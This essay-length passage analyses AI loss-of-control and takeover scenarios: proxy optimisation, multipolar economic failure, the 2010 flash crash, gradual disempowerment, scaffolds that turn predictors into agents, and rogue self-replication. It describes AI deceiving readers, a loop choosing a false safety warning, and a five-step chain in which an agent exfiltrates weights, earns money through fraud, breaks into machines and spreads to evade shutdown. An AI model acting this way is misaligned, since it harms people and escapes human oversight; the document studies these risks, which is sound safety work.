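Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. A campaign can persuade Bob by trial and error because it soon finds out which messages work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping him vote wisely, because the effects of Alice's government on society may take years to appear, and people may still disagree about whether they are good.

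Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects easily measured goals to gain influence relative to other goals. Police forces would reduce complaints, partly by suppressing them. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. At first people would notice such problems and choose better proxies. Eventually, he thinks, society would become too complicated for anyone to correct by reasoning about it, and correction would also be left to systems that optimise something easy to measure. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", most people might get richer for much of the time, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

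The second half of Christiano's essay covers a separate danger, AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while they are too weak to do otherwise. That would be the usual kind of takeover by goal-directed AI, and the "whimper" scenario in the first half doesn't depend on it.

It is less clear that the whimper could happen with narrow systems. Sam Clarke's short summary of the essay describes many agentic systems that gradually become more intelligent and more general. A narrow program rewarded for reducing complaints about a police force might learn to make the complaint form longer. But to hide the force's failures for ten years, it would have to anticipate journalists, surveys and unhappy officers, which takes a broad understanding of the world. Developers could probably give a system with that much understanding a better instruction than "reduce complaints".

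A defender could reply that a system may understand an instruction without having learned to follow it. Developers who can't see how a system reasons have to compare versions by their measured results, so they may still pick the one that is best at looking good. This reply is reasonable, but it concerns general systems. For narrow systems, the argument supports only smaller harms, like the long complaint form.

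### When optimising a proxy starts to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when a proxy that helps at first will later do harm. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of *L* features of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only *J* < *L* of these features, and the machine keeps increasing the objective's value.

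Two features are enough to show the effect. Suppose someone has ten free hours each weekend and spends *x* of them on a video site and *y* on everything else, so that

*x* + *y* = 10

The true value of the weekend is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so an extra hour of either activity adds the most value when there is little of it. The site's algorithm counts only *x*.

| Hours on the site (the proxy) | Hours for everything else | True value |
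|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Between two and five hours, the algorithm benefits the viewer. By eight hours the whole gain is gone, and after that the true value falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. The proxy rises throughout the table, so a company that tracked only the proxy would see steady improvement. A company that checked the true value early on would also be pleased, because both numbers were rising then.

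Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the optimisation process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could give up a little of a missing feature in exchange for more of something the proxy counts, so the process wouldn't have settled.

That outcome needn't be terrible, so their second theorem gives the condition under which it is. The condition is that, for every level of true value *u*, the achievable states worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no feature can go to infinity while the total stays at or above *u*. If the condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given *u*, provided a missing feature can fall far enough. If it fails, a machine could optimise some proxy for ever while repeatedly returning to states worth at least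 some fixed amount.

The weekend meets the condition when both activities are measured on a logarithmic scale, with *a* = ln *x* and *b* = ln *y*. Neither *a* nor *b* can exceed ln 10, about 2.30. If their sum is at least *u*, neither can be lower than *u* − 2.30, so both stay within bounds. This means that no amount of video makes up for having no time to sleep. If the true value were *x* + *y*, it would be 10 however the viewer divided the weekend, and the algorithm would do no harm.

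Setting a minimum for the neglected feature also limits the damage. If a timer on the viewer's phone always kept one hour free, the value could not fall below 2.20. Many regulations work this way, including minimum wages and pollution limits, and regulators can set them without listing everything people care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can end up better off by changing the proxy at intervals, even if the machine behaves as badly as the current proxy permits. In the example, somebody would tell the algorithm to stop at five hours, or to start counting *y*. Both remedies need a person who notices the problem and has the power to act. The model doesn't include a way for people to lose that power, so the theorem supports Christiano's claim that proxies diverge from what people want, but not his further claim that people would become unable to fix them.

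### Evidence from recommender systems

The paper's example is a system that ranks posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community equally, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Each feature gets a score, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The best arrangement gives each feature a score of 5, for a total of 20. If scores can't go below zero, a system maximising the proxy gives revenue and engagement quality about 7.1 each and the other two zero, for a total of about 14.

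These numbers come from a model and don't measure any real site. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the gap between engagement and what people value contributes to misinformation, addiction and polarisation online. Such effects are hard to measure because people who use social media heavily differ from others in many ways.

One large experiment dealt with this by assigning feeds at random. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess of Princeton University and other academics, working with Meta, moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over the next three months, these users spent much less time on both platforms, so the ranking had evidently held people's attention. They also saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.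 The researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured.

This is evidence against the simple story that the ranking algorithm controls what voters think, but it is weaker evidence about slower effects. Three months is short, and the friends, publishers and politicians that users followed were still writing for the ranked feed. Critics also pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election, so the comparison group wasn't seeing a normal feed.

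Recommender systems also include a case where people replaced a bad proxy. YouTube's early recommendations maximised clicks, which rewarded misleading titles, and the company later changed the system to learn from viewer feedback. YouTube had a commercial reason to make this change, so the case shows that an owner can replace a proxy it dislikes, but not that the public could make a company abandon a profitable but harmful one.

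### Competition that no company can leave

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, gives a reason why correcting one company's proxy might not help. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant, where it doesn't much matter who is in front. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

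Critch's main example is an economy that he calls the production web. Companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that keep slower human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and eventually need nothing from outside. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the web isn't serving people's long-term interests, its factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

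Critch then changes the details. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate too. The ending stays the same, because competition rewards companies that produce faster and drives out those that don't. A company that adopted a kinder objective would lose business to companies that hadn't. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure and building ways for companies to cooperate, as well as giving individual AI systems better goals.

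The variations show that the story doesn't depend on which job software takes first. They are weaker evidence that real economies behave this way, since Critch wrote all the endings. He mentions research finding that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and that competitive pressures will probably differ between industries. The production web is also far from narrow. Its software manages people, negotiates, writes code and designs factories. Each product might be specialised, but together they can do nearly everything a human economy does.

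Critch's shortest story needs much less generality. Two hostile countries each build a system to detect an attack and set it to retaliate automatically with their full arsenal. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people give the order to retaliate, but the faulty system gives them false information and the result is the same. Neither system needs information about anything except missiles. This would be an irreversible disaster caused by narrow systems, although no AI would hold power afterwards.

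### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Something similar but milder happened on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Kevin Drum (2010), a journalist at *Mother Jones*, noted that events in Greece had already made investors nervous. A single firm then tried to hedge its investments against losses by selling about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

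The firm used a program designed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume served as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. It was a poor proxy that afternoon because high-speed trading firms were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster as genuine buyers became scarcer.

The two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, released their final findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the futures trade press, reports that the firm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In total, traders selling to reduce their holdings, as opposed to reselling within minutes, sold a net 80,000, while traders who wanted to hold the contracts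 bought only about 50,000. Selling was 13 times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days, and buying was 10 times.

The fall spread because traders who see the same thing priced differently in two markets buy in the cheaper one and sell in the other. By 2:45:28, offers to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had dropped to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level. Trading in individual stocks also broke down, and a few briefly sold for a penny.

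At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the E-Mini's exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices steadied once trading resumed. The E-Mini recovered first and SPY followed. SEC (2010) slides from later that month also date the rebound from the pause. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market, so the pause had worked without anyone fixing the program or switching it off. Trading in individual shares took some minutes longer to settle, and the exchanges later cancelled trades at the most extreme prices.

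The crash is good evidence that domains can be coupled so tightly that a failure in one reaches the others within seconds. None of the trading programs had any concept of a crash, and the regulators found no attempt at manipulation. The crash is also good evidence that people can regain control over narrow systems. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules that stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

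But the recovery depended on some favourable conditions. No person could have reacted in time, so the safeguard worked only because engineers had installed it beforehand. Traders had little reason to defeat it, since very few gain from a market that has stopped working. Prices could also recover because the companies behind the shares hadn't changed. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later warned that five seconds might not be enough if real bad news were driving the fall. And everyone could do without the E-Mini for five seconds, whereas pausing the production web would interrupt the supply of food.

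### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about what happens to institutions that no longer need people. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' reliance on human work may matter more, though it is less visible. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend.

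Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police would need its citizens even less. Similarly, an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of them, but this limit would disappear if machines could keep the ideology going.

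These changes would reinforce one another. A government might respond to unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would then rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people become richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

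Christiano's whimper scenario comes from choosing the wrong targets, so better targets would help to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism could operate even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because owners would have less and less reason to care what other people wanted. It also doesn't require any AI to seek power, so removing goal-directedness might not keep people in control.

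Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a much weaker challenge to removing generality, because they assume that machines become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions". They contrast this with earlier inventions, which automated particular tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into other work. So by their own account, ordinary narrow automation hasn't displaced people in this way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stayed narrow, people would still do most of the work that gives them their influence.

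A very large number of narrow products might together cover almost every job, as in Drexler's services model. But unless software also identifies each new job and builds a system for it, some people will still be needed, though they may be a small, well-paid minority.

### Decline, loss of control or takeover

Many readers object that these accounts describe bad government and social decline and have little to do with AI takeover. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or a gradual collapse already under way. Tobias Baumann added that organisations have always optimised what is easy to measure, and that AI might make this better or worse. The objection holds if a takeover requires AI systems to gain power, since no AI holds power in a badly regulated economy full of trading programs and engagement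 algorithms.

The usual reply is that people who have permanently lost the ability to shape their future are no better off if nobody intended the loss. This reply requires a definition based on the outcome, such as the test in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and no single defining event.

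Both sides can be right by their own definitions, but they still have a factual disagreement about whether the loss would be irreversible if nothing were trying to prevent people from reversing it. Badly governed countries have often recovered, YouTube changed its algorithm, and a five-second pause in trading ended the worst of the flash crash. Kulveit and colleagues answer that past governments and economies could recover because they still needed people, so history is a poor guide to a world in which they don't.

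A loss of control could also become permanent in other ways, some of which don't need an AI that resists correction. People may depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would do more immediate harm than leaving it on. A country that tried to correct the problem alone might fall behind its rivals, as Christiano expects. Either situation would make correction very difficult but not impossible, and the difficulty would depend on whether countries acted together. A gradual loss of control with no power-seeking AI could therefore meet the standard of permanence, but that standard is high.

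Carl Shulman, also commenting on Christiano's essay, doubted that people could keep partial control for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse problems such as manipulation by click-maximising algorithms, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that a takeover by force would probably follow his "whimper", perhaps about a year later, but he had focused on the earlier period because it contained the last chances to prevent the takeover. On that view, proxies and drift make people vulnerable, and goal-directed AI then takes advantage.

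### Who supplies the missing generality

A company that uses fifty narrow systems is still general and capable as a whole, and it pursues profit. Its managers decide which markets to enter, its lawyers deal with regulators, and its engineers adapt each system when circumstances change. The three-property claim therefore holds if it is about the whole arrangement, with people supplying the generality and some of the goals. It also holds if it is about single systems, as long as these cases amount to loss of control and not takeover. The cases do show that a society relying on narrow tools could suffer serious and lasting harm.

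People supply the generality that narrow systems lack, and they can withdraw it. Engineers can refuse to maintain a system, officials can leak documents and employees can strike. A society with general AI might not have this protection. But a single manager who objects may lose the job to one who doesn't, and some of the people in charge may like the arrangement because it makes them rich or keeps them in office. In that case people would be seizing power with the help of AI, and removing generality from the AI wouldn't prevent it.

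If the company replaces its managers, lawyers and engineers with software that can do their work, it no longer needs their consent. But it is then no longer relying on narrow systems, unless the software is a patchwork of them of the kind Tomašev and colleagues describe.

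## General predictors run by software or by people

When a society relies on narrow tools, people supply the generality. A general predictor may contain more knowledge about nearly every subject than any person has, but it lacks a goal that favors one outcome over another. A goal is much easier to supply than generality, because anyone can type one in.

The Scientist AI design is meant to stop a predictor from developing goals by itself, but it can't stop someone from writing down a goal and asking the predictor how to reach it.

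### The loop that turns answers into actions

Suppose a travel agency has a predictor that answers questions in text and remembers nothing between them. A programmer who wants it to find customers could write this:

```
goal = "Sign up 1,000 new customers by June"     # GOAL
history = ""                                     # MEMORY

repeat until June:
    question = "An expert agent has this goal: " + goal
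             + " Steps and results so far: " + history
             + " What does the agent do next?"
    action  = predictor(question)                # GENERALITY, CAPABILITY
    result  = carry_out(action)                  # AFFORDANCES
    history = history + action + result          # FEEDBACK
```

The goal is one line of text. The memory is a record the program keeps, so a fresh copy of the predictor can continue each round where the last one stopped. The affordances come from `carry_out`, ordinary software that might send emails, buy advertisements or make payments. The autonomy comes from `repeat`, which runs each step without anyone's approval. If an advertisement fails, the program adds the failure to the history, and the predictor takes it into account in its next answer. The loop steers around obstacles toward a fixed target, which is all Soares means by wanting.

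This version imitates, so its actions are roughly as good as those of the expert agents the predictor can model. Scientist AI returns probabilities instead of text, so a programmer would more naturally list possible actions, ask how likely each is to reach the goal, and carry out the highest-scoring one. Suppose the predictor gives 0.35 for a price cut, 0.42 for advertising and 0.61 for spreading a false safety warning about a rival. The program would spread the warning, even though the predictor answered accurately and had no preferences. With enough candidates, such a search could also find harmful plans that no human expert would have thought of.

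The proponents of Scientist AI accept that a loop like this could turn their predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that their 2026 guarantees "do not preclude" it. In 2025 they also warned that feeding new observations back into the system could give it situational awareness. Asking the system for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking even without a formal reward, because picking the most promising plans resembles maximising one.

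### What the same model gains from a scaffold

Experiments show that it takes little to turn a language model into an agent. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and choosing an action. They gave one or two worked examples to PaLM, a Google model trained only to predict text. On a set of simulated household tasks, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained specifically for such tasks. Because PaLM had not been trained to pursue any goal, this is the closest available test of the loop above.

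Later experiments changed the scaffold but not the model. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold. The agent's score on a sample of software repair tasks from SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In late 2025 the company Poetiq wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a program that repeatedly proposes, tests and revises solutions. According to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test, this raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent. The cost per puzzle also rose, from less than a dollar to about $31.

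A good scaffold can also be very short. The core of mini-SWE-agent, released in 2025, is about 100 lines of Python, and with a strong model it completed around 65 per cent of the repair tasks in one version of SWE-bench. Most of the skill evidently came from the model. As models improve, an outsider may need less engineering to turn one into a capable agent.

The 2025 results come from models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions and use tools, so they don't show how well a very capable predictor without that training would perform in a loop. It might do worse, as Branwen's argument about learning suggests, but PaLM's results make complete failure seem unlikely.

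### What a readable goal is worth

Keeping goals out of the predictor still has two substantial benefits, even if outsiders can easily add a goal.

People can read and change a goal written in a scaffold, just as the hospital moving its patient records could rewrite its brief, but a goal that an agent acquired in training is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can reliably interpret. Bengio and colleagues also restrict how a scaffold may use tools. The predictor may search a database or run a program only to answer the current question more accurately, and any trained component that chooses tools must be scored on that accuracy, not on its effects in the world.

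The other benefit is an impartial check. Before the program spreads the false warning, it can use the predictor to estimate how likely the warning is to cause serious harm. The predictor has no goals, so it has no reason to distort the estimate, as a model with the goal of gaining the 1,000 customers might.

Both benefits have limits. The agency's goal is readable but includes nothing about false warnings. Those come up during the search, so an auditor would have to read the history as well as the goal. A loop that took one action a second would add 86,400 entries to that history each day.

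Searching through many actions also makes the check more likely to fail. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes only one dangerous action in 10,000. If the program considers 10,000 dangerous actions, one will get through on average, and the program may well choose it. The risk is greatest when safe actions rarely reach the goal, because the program then has little else to choose from. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that when a goal is hard to satisfy within safety rules, the search may end up in loopholes in those rules.

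Whoever writes the loop can leave out the check, but a company that runs the predictor on its own computers can apply the check to every answer before sending it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the predictor without the check. Even on the company's computers, a loop can be hard to recognise, because each request looks like a separate question about a hypothetical agent.

Finally, a developer who wanted a better agent could train the predictor on the results of the agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover this case, because training would then favour predictors for the effects of their answers. The goal would no longer be only in the readable code.

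### A classifier that becomes a chess player

Some critics doubt that there is a clear difference between a predictor and an agent. One reader, commenting on the announcement of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, described a system that only classifies chess moves by quality. The reader argued that labelling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would make it a chess player without changing anything inside it.

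Researchers have trained neural networks on positions from 10 million human games to predict the value a strong chess engine gives each possible move. The networks only predict these values, but a program that always plays the move with the highest predicted value can play chess well without searching ahead.

Suppose a network gives three moves values of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.08. A program that uses the network to pick the highest-valued move plays to win, while one that uses it to pick the lowest plays to lose. The critic is therefore right that nobody can tell whether a system is an agent by inspecting only its most skilful part. But the example also supports Bengio and colleagues, because the preference for winning is in a short rule that anyone can read and reverse.

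Another reader argued that a system becomes an agent as soon as somebody plans to act on its advice. The best reply in the discussion starts from the idea that powerful agents are worrying because they choose outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Suppose an engineer always does the opposite of what an adviser recommends. An adviser that knows this and wants a bridge built will recommend against building it. A predictor asked for the chance that the bridge would collapse under a 40-tonne lorry should give the same number whatever the engineer intends to do.

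This is a good test. With the loop, the predictor's answers still don't depend on how anyone will use them, but the program as a whole chooses its actions for their effects. The person who replied agreed that a scaffold with feedback could in principle produce dangerous agency.

The same person ranked training methods by how likely they are to produce an agent. Training a system that takes many actions a second for years and scoring it on a company's share price ranked highest. Rewarding language models for results on shorter tasks, as developers do today, ranked several steps lower, and scoring systems directly on their answers ranked lowest. The critic accepted that moving down the ranking makes agency less likely, but doubted that the protection would survive superhuman ability. A third reader argued that if training without outcomes is less efficient, a developer who needs a certain level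 of ability will have to use more computation. That might bring back some of the agency, though nobody has measured the net effect.

### Danger in the answers

Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer, argued in 2022 that the danger comes from how good a model's answers are. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model with no wants, no memory and only about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought per answer. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, has it turn each idea into code, and runs the code.

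The model writes a program that tries many ideas because it has learned to give good answers and such a program is a good answer to the question, not because it has a hidden plan to become an agent. In Veedrac's worst case, the user runs the program and some copies of the model detect that their efforts are badly coordinated. They write new programs to keep records, shut down the less organised branches and spread to other computers. The agent is a collection of crude scripts that gets all its intelligence from the model.

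If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend using a different model. If the user accepts only advice, the advice might include technology that is dangerous no matter who uses it. Veedrac concludes that a system that is extremely good at general tasks makes dangerous options available, and that agents are the easiest way to act on them.

The story makes a strong case that goals can enter through a question, but a weaker one that disaster would follow. Copies of a model that can think for only ten seconds would have to form a well-organised system, and Veedrac describes this but doesn't show that it would happen. In the main version of the story, the user also reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac concedes that this would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the program run.

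A reader commenting on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* took the argument to imply that agency and the power to optimise are unrelated, and called that clearly false. The objection has some merit. An extremely precise measurement of a steel rod is a highly optimised answer, but it is only a number. An answer becomes dangerous when it describes what to do and the question leaves open many ways of doing it, as "How can I get the most paperclips?" does and "How long is this rod?" does not. An operator who avoided such open-ended questions would be much safer, but would also give up much of what people want from a superhuman adviser.

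### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can also influence the world without anyone asking it for a plan. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this ruled out reliable economic forecasting, since a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how three later scholars showed that if outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes.

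Traffic forecasts tend to defeat themselves. Suppose the share of drivers who take the motorway is

share = 0.8 − 0.6 × forecast share

If the forecast is 0.7, many drivers avoid the motorway and the share who use it is only 0.38. The only forecast that comes true is 0.5, so an accurate predictor must publish that.

Other forecasts fulfil themselves. *Performative Prediction* by Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named the field of machine learning that studies forecasts that affect outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) includes the example of a bank that charges a customer more because it predicts that the customer is a poor credit risk. The higher payments then change the customer's finances.

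The same event may have many possible self-fulfilling forecasts. In the example of the marker on a line from Bengio and colleagues, any published chance of a step to the right between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true chance. A predictor that always gives 0.7 and one that always gives 0.3 are therefore both perfectly calibrated, but after 100 steps the marker will be about 40 places to the right of its start with the first and about 40 places to the left with the second. Calibration scores can't distinguish these two predictors.

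Rewarding accuracy over the long run makes the problem worse. The best guess about the next step is right half the time when the forecast is 0.5, but three quarters of the time when it is 0.75 or 0.25. A system trained to be right as often as possible in the future would therefore learn to push the marker hard in one direction. Bengio and colleagues argue against training for long-term accuracy because one good strategy is to make the world more predictable. Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive.

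Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), forecasters can always find forecasts that shape events and stay calibrated, but these may match the outcomes exactly while explaining none of the variation between them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms whose predictions have enough influence can also deliberately steer people toward whatever is most profitable.

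Bengio and colleagues propose asking the predictor what would happen if nobody read its forecast. This removes the freedom to choose between 0.3 and 0.7 in the marker example, but it gives the wrong answer for traffic. If 70 per cent of drivers would take the motorway without a forecast, the predictor outputs 0.7, and publishing that forecast reduces the share to 38 per cent.

The remedy is even less useful inside a scaffold, because an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts, so its program has to request predictions about a world that the system does affect. The critic of the 2025 paper also thought that the remedy would fail if copies of the AI colluded, and pointed out that several complete theories might fit the same data, leaving a superintelligent system some choice between consistent sets of answers. Collusion would need a predictor that already has preferences. The choice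 between theories could do harm by accident, but a system would also need preferences to use it to steer events. Scientist AI is meant to average over the theories, so the only freedom left would come from errors in the averaging.

### Predictors that model other AIs

Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a different risk in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear in a given situation. Someone might ask such a model to continue a document that begins like a brilliant future paper on AI safety. But by then, AIs may write most such papers, and some of those AIs may try to mislead their readers. An accurate predictor would then write what a deceptive AI would write.

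Asking a predictor for better work raises the risk that it will imitate an AI author. Suppose AIs wrote 1 per cent of the documents that the model considers possible. If half of the AI documents and a tenth of the human ones reach ordinary expert standard, a request for work of that standard has about a 5 per cent chance of leading the model to imitate an AI. If the request is for work that half of the AI documents but only one in 1,000 human documents could match, the chance is about 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but some increase is hard to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing situations in which a human author is more likely, such as an earlier date, and not asking for work too far beyond human ability. That restriction would limit how useful a superhuman predictor could be.

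Scientist AI avoids the simplest form of the problem, because people ask it whether a statement is true, not what some author would write. The imitating loop brings the problem back, since it queries the predictor about what an agent would do next. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest predictor can model a malicious agent without becoming one. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, the predictor would also predict the harm the agent would cause, making the guardrail more likely to withhold the answer. This works as long as the scaffold uses the guardrail and the predictor identifies the agent as malicious.

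### People as the wrapper

A person can also complete the loop. If an employee reads the predictor's answer, does what it suggests and types in the result, the employee replaces `carry_out`. Whether this is safer depends on how often the employee refuses.

In a 2012 exchange with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. He wanted such a tool to explain the action it recommended, its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought Yudkowsky's institute had neglected this possibility. Branwen later criticised the proposal.

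Yudkowsky replied that people can judge a suggested route because they already understand roads. A plan for something very hard, such as curing a disease, could have more consequences than anyone could read about. The tool would have to choose which ones to mention, so it would need to know what people care about, and giving it that knowledge was much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Language models have since weakened this part of the reply, because they are fairly good at guessing which side effects a reader would want to hear about. They have done much less to help users check a plan that only the AI understands.

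People often don't check an AI's advice even when they could. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed mammograms to 27 radiologists along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, which the radiologists were free to reject. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

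Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments with 1,372 people who answered reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. Participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback didn't remove the effect. The puzzles were short and little depended on them, so the result may not apply to a government minister with a staff of advisers.

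Evidence from real work is more mixed. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. That approach may suit a coding agent, whose mistakes people can usually undo, better than an agent that moves money or controls machines.

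An employee who trusts a predictor too much will copy its mistakes, but if the predictor has no goals, those mistakes won't serve a plan of its own. A goal-directed adviser could exploit that trust. The employee's own aims matter more. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use Scientist AI to design propaganda, model voters or work out how to suppress political opposition. An honest predictor would help such a person as well as it helps anyone else, unless a guardrail withheld the answers.

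Having people rather than software run a predictor adds the most safety when its answers are easier to check than to find. A chemist can test a proposed catalyst in an afternoon without understanding how the predictor found it. Nobody can test a twenty-year economic strategy that way, so a government that adopts one based on the predictor's output will learn whether the strategy was right only after most of the consequences have occurred.

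## Weak AIs that copy themselves in large numbers

The last of the three options is to remove capability. Suppose developers built general agents that pursue goals, but none better than skilled people at hacking, persuasion, strategy or anything else that matters for a takeover. One such agent with bad aims would be about as dangerous as one dishonest employee. But an agent is software that can be copied, and a million copies with the same aims could be far more dangerous than one.

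The agents would have to become numerous, either because people run many of them or because they are replicators, which obtain computing resources and run more copies of themselves without human help.

### The rogue replication model

METR described a threat of the second kind in 2024 and called it rogue replication. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, summarise it as a distinct class of threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The chain of events runs like this:

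1. A model's weights leave its developer's control. A thief may take them, the model may copy them out, or the developer may publish them for anyone to download.
2. An agent running on those weights earns money, for example through freelance work or fraud.
3. It rents computing power, or breaks into machines that belong to other people.
4. It installs its weights and scaffold on the new machine and starts a copy, which repeats the process.
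5. The copies spread across many owners and countries, so nobody can stop them all at a single point.

The first step, getting a copy of the weights, is easier for weak AIs. Companies guard the weights of their best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model, so an AI running on one doesn't need to steal its weights. The first AIs to replicate successfully would therefore probably run on models somewhat less capable than the best.

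Some agents could skip the first step. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which tested agents in a computer cluster, explains that an agent built on a closed model copies only its software and settings, because each copy can keep sending requests to the company that runs the model. Such copies are small and start quickly, but they all depend on one company, which could stop them all by closing their accounts.

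A replicator also needs a goal. Air and colleagues distinguish agents that people release deliberately, as criminals release computer worms, from agents that spread on their own initiative. Deliberate release is the easier case, because a person supplies the goal. That person might want to steal money or keep long-term access to other people's networks.

### A model of growth

Let *b* be the number of new copies that each existing copy makes per week, on average, and *d* the fraction of copies that people shut down, or that fail, per week. If both rates stay constant, a population that starts with *N*₀ copies has this size after *t* weeks:

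*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*)

The sign of *b* − *d* decides whether the population grows or shrinks. The table starts from ten copies.

| *b* | *d* | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.10 | Doubles every 2.8 weeks and reaches a million in about 46 weeks |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | Doubles every 14 weeks and reaches a million in about four and a half years |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Halves every 14 weeks and is down to about one copy after 46 weeks |

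Defenders can slow or stop the population's growth without finding every copy quickly. Raising *d* from 0.10 to 0.30 delays the population from reaching a million by about three and a half years, and raising it a little further makes the population die out.

Luck matters while the population is small. If copies appear and disappear independently at these rates, and *b* is greater than *d*, the chance that the whole population eventually dies out is

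(*d* / *b*)^*N*₀

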